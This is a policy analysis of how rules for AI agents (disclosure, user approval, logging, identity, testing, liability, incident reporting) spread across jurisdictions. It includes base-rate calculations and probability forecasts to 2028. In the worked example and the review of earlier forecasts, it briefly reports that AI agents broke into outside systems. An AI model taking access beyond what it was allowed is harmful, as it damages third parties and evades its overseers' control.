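If governments are in a race to the bottom, a government should weaken its rules after a rival jurisdiction has weakened its own, and officials should justify the change by citing the investment they would otherwise lose. The order matters because governments also relax laws that are badly drafted or hard to apply.

AI companies have encouraged governments to expect such a race. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has warned that AI development will move to jurisdictions with minimal oversight, and Google has argued that policymakers pay too much attention to risks and too little to the cost of regulation.

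No rival had weakened an equivalent law before the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI. President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025, but the part of that order closest to EU law covered developers of the largest models, and the EU began enforcing its own rules for those developers on time. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, names industry pressure as one cause of the delay, which fits the third part of the prediction but not the first.

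China was meanwhile tightening its rules. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration told local authorities to penalise several popular apps, including the video editor Jianying, for failing to label AI-generated content. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law had already raised the maximum fine for serious violations to 10 million yuan, about 1.5 million dollars. These rules serve political control as well as safety, but they still raise costs for companies that compete with American and European ones.

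**Colorado.** Critics of Colorado's 2024 law said it would stifle innovation, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, so the justification matches. But Colorado's rivals had no similar law to weaken. Federal pressure was also heavier than the state's own account suggests. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing the law on 27 April 2026, three days after the Justice Department joined the suit against it. The governor signed the replacement 17 days after the court's order. The new law still carries penalties of up to 20,000 dollars per violation.

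**Data centres.** A race happens only if investors really leave or governments believe they will. Kässi and Lehdonvirta found no measurable loss of data centres after countries restricted data exports. *Regulating the cloud*, a thesis they supervised and so not an independent check, concluded that the largest cloud companies choose sites mainly for energy, economies of scale and existing networks, and adapt to data transfer rules through contracts and reorganisation. Neither study covers rules on what software may do.

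None of these cases fits the full prediction. Chile comes closer, since its government cited investment when it abandoned a European-style bill, but it had no law to weaken.

Fear of competition may stop governments from acting first, as with the small cities in Shipan and Volden's study. If so, many bills would never be introduced and few laws would be repealed, so the cases here would understate this effect.

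### Seven duties for AI agents

The Chinese policy, the Singaporean framework and the general laws in Europe and the United States cover seven main duties between them. "Binding" in this table means a law or regulation imposes the duty, even if the text does not mention agents.

| Duty | China | EU | Singapore | United States | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that it is AI | Binding for human-like services and generated content | Binding since August 2026 | Advice | Binding in some states, for some uses | Privacy notices; California's 2018 bot law |
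| User approval of consequential acts | Policy aim | Binding for payments; human oversight of high-risk uses from December 2027 | Advice, with a list | No general duty | Limits on automated decisions |
| Logging | Research aim for important uses | Binding for high-risk uses from December 2027 | Advice | Colorado requires some records from January 2027 | Record-keeping under data protection law |
| Identity and registration | Platforms running; officials plan a compulsory code | Registration of high-risk systems, not of individual agents | Advice to tie each agent to a person or department | Research by NIST | China's filing system for algorithms |
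| Testing in sensitive sectors | Policy aim; mandatory security standard due around the end of 2027 | Binding for high-risk uses from December 2027 | Voluntary testing guide | Voluntary for the most capable models | Medical device rules; bank supervision |
| Liability | Court guidance on AI generally | Product liability rules extend to software from December 2026 | Existing law | California bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously | Product liability |
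| Incident reporting | General cybersecurity rules | Binding for the most capable models; for high-risk uses from December 2027 | No duty | Binding for the largest developers in California, and in New York from January 2027 | Data breach notices |

**Disclosure** has spread furthest, partly because it is cheap. It can spread without a law. An expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said that Chile's consumer agency had recommended it despite industry resistance, and that chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves.

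**User approval** has a looser precedent. Min argues in *The ADM moment* that privacy law will govern agents more than AI law will. AI laws mostly regulate a product when it enters the market, whereas privacy law applies every time software processes personal data. Min adds that the right to human involvement in privacy law rests on self-determination, so it would still apply even if AI became more accurate than people.

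More of these rules are coming. From 10 December 2026, Australian companies must explain in their privacy policies how software uses personal data to make significant decisions. European regulators have chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of their joint enforcement work in 2027, which could affect the hiring agent in Lyon. But these rules protect people from decisions made about them, so they help a rejected job applicant more than a traveller whose own agent books the wrong hotel.

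Many texts cover **testing**, but few are specific. Of the 136 provisions on testing that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 let organisations assess themselves and 30 allowed for an independent assessor; some allowed both. Most did not define a passing result. Only four, from Australia and India, covered tests of whether people can stop or override a system, which matters a great deal for agents.

Financial regulators are likely to act sooner than legislatures. Schwab and colleagues rated 15 of the 21 provisions in financial guidance as enforceable in practice, although none created a statutory duty, because a bank cannot easily ignore its supervisor.

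Liability rules differ on whether contracts can shift the cost. Singapore's framework leaves much of this to the parties. Colorado's new law voids clauses that make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of decision software, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A Denver employer, for example, could not use such a clause to make the seller of its hiring agent pay for the employer's own discrimination.

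Among the cases compared, **incident reporting** has the widest gap between the original rule and the versions adopted elsewhere. Half of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied had no reporting duty of their own, and outside the EU no AI provider in the sample had a binding duty to report serious incidents. Some governments rely on existing channels for reporting data leaks or cyberattacks, but these can miss an agent that causes serious harm without leaking personal data or interrupting a service.

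### Turning a precedent into a base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable cases, and it gives a forecast a starting point. For the spread of a rule, the yearly adoption rate is:

*h* = new adopters in a year ÷ jurisdictions still without the rule at the start of that year

If the rate stays constant, the chance that a given jurisdiction adopts the rule within *t* years is:

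1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

The term in brackets is the chance that a jurisdiction goes one year without adopting the rule. Raising it to the power *t* gives the chance that the jurisdiction still hasn't adopted the rule after *t* years, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that it has.

The calculation depends on how many jurisdictions could adopt. Swift (2023), in *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows*, reports that Greenleaf found 162 countries with a data protection law in 2023, at least 20 more considering one, and 36 UN members with neither a law nor a bill. These add up to about 218 jurisdictions, including some self-governing territories.

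At the start of 2021, 145 countries had a data privacy law and about 73 did not. *Now 157 Countries* (Greenleaf 2022) counted 12 more with a law by March 2022. Treating that period as one year gives a yearly chance of adoption of *h* = 12 ÷ 73, or 16 percent, and a two-year chance of 1 − 0.84², or about 30 percent. But that period was unusually busy, and only about 15 of the 73 countries (21 percent) adopted a law in 2021 and 2022 together.

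Rates are steadier when measured over longer periods. The figures for each decade come from Greenleaf and Cottier's *2020 ends a decade of 62 new data privacy laws*, and the later ones come from Greenleaf's subsequent counts. The figures are based on the assumption that countries adopted laws at an even pace within each period.

| Period | New countries | Average number without a law at the start of each year | *h* | Chance of adoption within two years |
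|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 10 | 214 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 1980s | 10 | 204 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 1990s | 20 | 189 | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 2000s | 40 | 160 | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 2010s | 62 | 110 | 5.6% | 10.9% |
| 2021–22 | 15 | 69 | 10.8% | 20.5% |
| 2023–24 | 12 | 55 | 10.9% | 20.6% |

The rate rose about twentyfold in fifty years. It held steady in the 2020s, although the number of new laws fell because fewer countries were left to adopt one.

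### A worked example: user approval

Suppose we want to forecast how many jurisdictions will, by the end of 2028, about two years away, legally require agents to get a user's approval before certain actions. A suitable panel is the EU, China, the United States and the 17 non-EU countries in Schwab and colleagues' sample, 20 jurisdictions in all. None of the four jurisdictions in the table of duties has a binding rule of this kind written for agents, and we assume the other 16 have none either.

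1. **Choose a precedent.** Data protection laws in the 2010s give *h* = 5.6 percent. Governments knew the model well by then, but many had not yet adopted it. The panel consists of governments that already write technology rules, so the rate of the 1970s would be too low.
2. **Adjust for strictness.** An approval duty changes how a product works, so it will meet more resistance than a general law. In the environmental study by Holzinger and colleagues, countries were only half as alike in the exact settings of a policy as in whether they had one. Halving the rate gives 2.8 percent.
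3. **Adjust for American opposition.** An approval duty would cover every seller and not only a few American companies, so a cut of one fifth seems enough. That gives 2.2 percent.
4. **Adjust for incidents.** Agents have already broken into outside systems, and the rush to consider age limits for social media shows how quickly public alarm can move governments, though far fewer brought a ban into force. Doubling the rate gives 4.5 percent.
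5. **Apply the formula.** The chance for each jurisdiction is 1 − 0.955², or about 9 percent. Across 20 jurisdictions, that implies one or two adopters.

If the jurisdictions decided independently, the chance of at least three adopters would be about 25 percent. The adjustments in steps 2 to 4 are judgements, and the cases support their direction better than their size.

The choice of precedent matters far more. With the same adjustments, the 1980s rate gives a chance below 0.1 percent, and the 2023–24 rate gives 67 percent.

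The short record of incident reporting rules offers a check. Since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, only the United States, through California, appears to have joined the EU in making AI developers report serious incidents. One adopter among 19 jurisdictions in 28 months gives *h* = 2.3 percent. Doubling that rate to account for incidents implies a 48 percent chance that at least two more of the remaining 18 will follow by the end of 2028. Doubling 5.6 percent instead would give a 92 percent chance.

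### Forecasts to the end of 2028

The probabilities below are the author's judgement, with these calculations as a starting point. Unless it says otherwise, each statement concerns the same panel of 20 jurisdictions on 31 December 2028. A rule counts as binding if it is a statute, a regulation or a mandatory standard in force. A state law is enough for the United States to count, and the EU counts as one jurisdiction.

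| Duty | Statement to check | Probability | Would raise it | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | At least six have a binding duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | 70% | Brazil passes its bill | More governments follow Chile's new approach |
| User approval | At least three have a binding rule, naming AI agents, that requires the user's approval before some actions | 20% | A wave of unauthorised purchases by agents | Banks and card companies refund customers without a law |
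| Logging | At least three have a binding duty to keep logs of what AI does in sensitive uses | 50% | China's security standard requires logs | The EU postpones its duties again |
| Identity and registration | China makes an identity code or registration compulsory for at least some agents | 60% | Officials publish a start date | The pilots fail, or companies adopt the code anyway |
| | At least two other countries anywhere do the same | 10% | China offers the system with its infrastructure projects | Foreign companies cannot register in China |
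| Testing in sensitive sectors | Financial regulators in at least four tell firms, in rules or guidance, to test AI agents | 75% | Singapore's 2027 consultation produces a text that others can copy | Regulators decide that existing guidance is enough |
| Liability | At least three have a statute or a ruling by their highest court that a company cannot escape liability because its AI acted autonomously | 20% | A prominent case in which a company tries this defence | Courts reach the same result under ordinary law |
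| Incident reporting | At least four have a binding duty on AI developers to report serious incidents | 60% | South Korea's draft rules include one | Developers' voluntary reports satisfy governments |

The forecast for incident reporting lies between the two calculated figures. South Korea was consulting on a notification for the most powerful models when Schwab and colleagues wrote, so one of the two extra adopters may already be preparing its rule. European pressure will probably continue too. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what they changed afterwards.

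The figure for user approval is slightly below the calculated 25 percent because a law takes time to draft and a rule announced in 2028 may take effect later. The EU is also at an early stage. In November 2026 the AI Act's advisory forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, was still discussing agents as a possible topic.

Testing has the highest probability mainly because guidance counts in that forecast. If only a binding law that named agents counted, the probability would be about 25 percent.

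Three outcomes for the rules as a whole cover every possibility:

| Outcome | Statement to check | Probability | Would raise it | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad convergence | At least ten of the 20 have binding rules on at least five of the seven duties | 5% | A US federal law with European-style duties, or an accident that hurts people in several countries | New American threats against foreign AI laws |
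| Convergence on a few duties, with separate regimes | Neither of the other two statements is true | 85% | Shared protocols that let one agent follow different national settings | Anything that raises the other two |
| General weakening | More of the 20 repeal a binding AI duty, or postpone one by at least a year, than bring a new one into force | 10% | A second long EU delay, or federal pre-emption that leaves nothing in place of state laws | A serious accident; a strict law from the new Congress |

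General weakening is unlikely partly because the EU, Colorado and New York have already enacted duties that are due to start before the end of 2028. Several jurisdictions would have to weaken their rules just to offset these. The middle outcome is broad enough to include two years in which little happens, so its high probability is less informative than the forecasts for individual duties.

The middle outcome will depend on how much companies vary their products between countries. Schwab and colleagues review two opposing arguments. The first is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give full EU documentation only to European customers, so separate regimes cost it little. The second is that the safety measures in the EU's code for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so companies that signed the code will in practice follow it worldwide. Both can be right, in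 which case only the duties on testing models would converge in practice.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Most public forecasts about AI legislation concern the United States. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, the crowd last estimated a 1 percent chance that a substantive federal AI law would pass in 2025, and none passed. That estimate took little skill because it was made so close to the deadline.

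Forecasters did worse at predicting court rulings. In February 2026, the crowd in Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) gave a 72 percent chance that a court would block part of California's law on the largest developers. Mills still described the law as in force in November, with penalties of up to a million dollars per violation, so the crowd was probably wrong. A court did block Colorado's AI law in spring 2026.

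Two questions on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, are still open.

- Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 24 percent in March 2026. Congress had not passed such a law by early December, and few working days remain.
- Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 37 percent in January 2026. It requires a new safety duty on private companies. Trump's June 2026 order probably does not qualify, because it asks developers to show new models to the government voluntarily.

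Both markets had very few participants, so their prices carry little information.

State of AI, an annual review of the field, predicted that Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. The December 2025 order stopped short of a ban, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on it.

In January, Fattahi (2026) published forecasts in *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation* that can now be partly tested. Fattahi expected the federal government to single out Colorado's law and cause litigation that left companies uncertain, which is close to what happened. Fattahi also expected the first major enforcement actions under the EU's high-risk duties to come after August 2026, but warned that the EU might delay the duties, which it did. Finally, Fattahi saw only a remote chance of global harmonisation without a major AI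 incident. Agents broke into outside systems that summer, and no global agreement had followed by December.

In the longest-running forecast, Greenleaf and Cottier projected in 2020 that more than 200 countries would have data protection laws by the end of the decade if the trend continued. The count was 172 in March 2025, and Greenleaf (2025) listed Gambia as the 173rd that September, although its president had yet to sign the bill. If 10.9 percent of the 46 countries without a law in March 2025 adopted one in the first year, and the same share of those remaining did so each year after, the total would be about 192 by the end of 2029. The 2020 projection is probably slightly too high, because the number of countries left to adopt keeps shrinking.

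Siegmann and Anderljung's predictions about the AI Act were also more accurate about which rules would spread than about which governments would adopt them. Across these examples, forecasters were more often right about the direction of events than about dates, courts and particular laws. This is another reason to keep the probabilities for specific duties away from 0 and 100 percent.

### Limits of the method

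Ten cases are too few to estimate how much strictness or American opposition slows the spread of a rule. Researchers are also more likely to notice rules that spread than rules that no other government took up, so the cases probably overstate how often rules spread.

The formula treats each government as deciding independently, but governments copy one another, so adoptions come in clusters. Even if the formula gets the average number of adopters right, it underestimates both the chance of no adopters and the chance of many. For example, South Korea might produce a good rule on incident reporting that four neighbours copy within a year, or no government might go first.

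The rate may also change suddenly. Data protection laws took four decades to reach a yearly rate above 5 percent, but governments now have international networks and ready translations, and AI agents are advancing much faster than computer databases did in the 1970s. A large accident involving agents could push the rate above even that of the 2020s.

Counting laws also hides differences in enforcement. South Korea's AI law would count as binding even though the government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and so would a law without a working regulator. Japan, by contrast, might change how companies build agents without adding to any of the counts above. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies read a ministry's guidance as an instruction to obey, and much of the compliance comes through government purchasing. Anyone checking the forecasts in 2028 should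 also look for the first fines, orders and refused contracts, because these are better evidence than the number of laws that a rule has changed what agents do.
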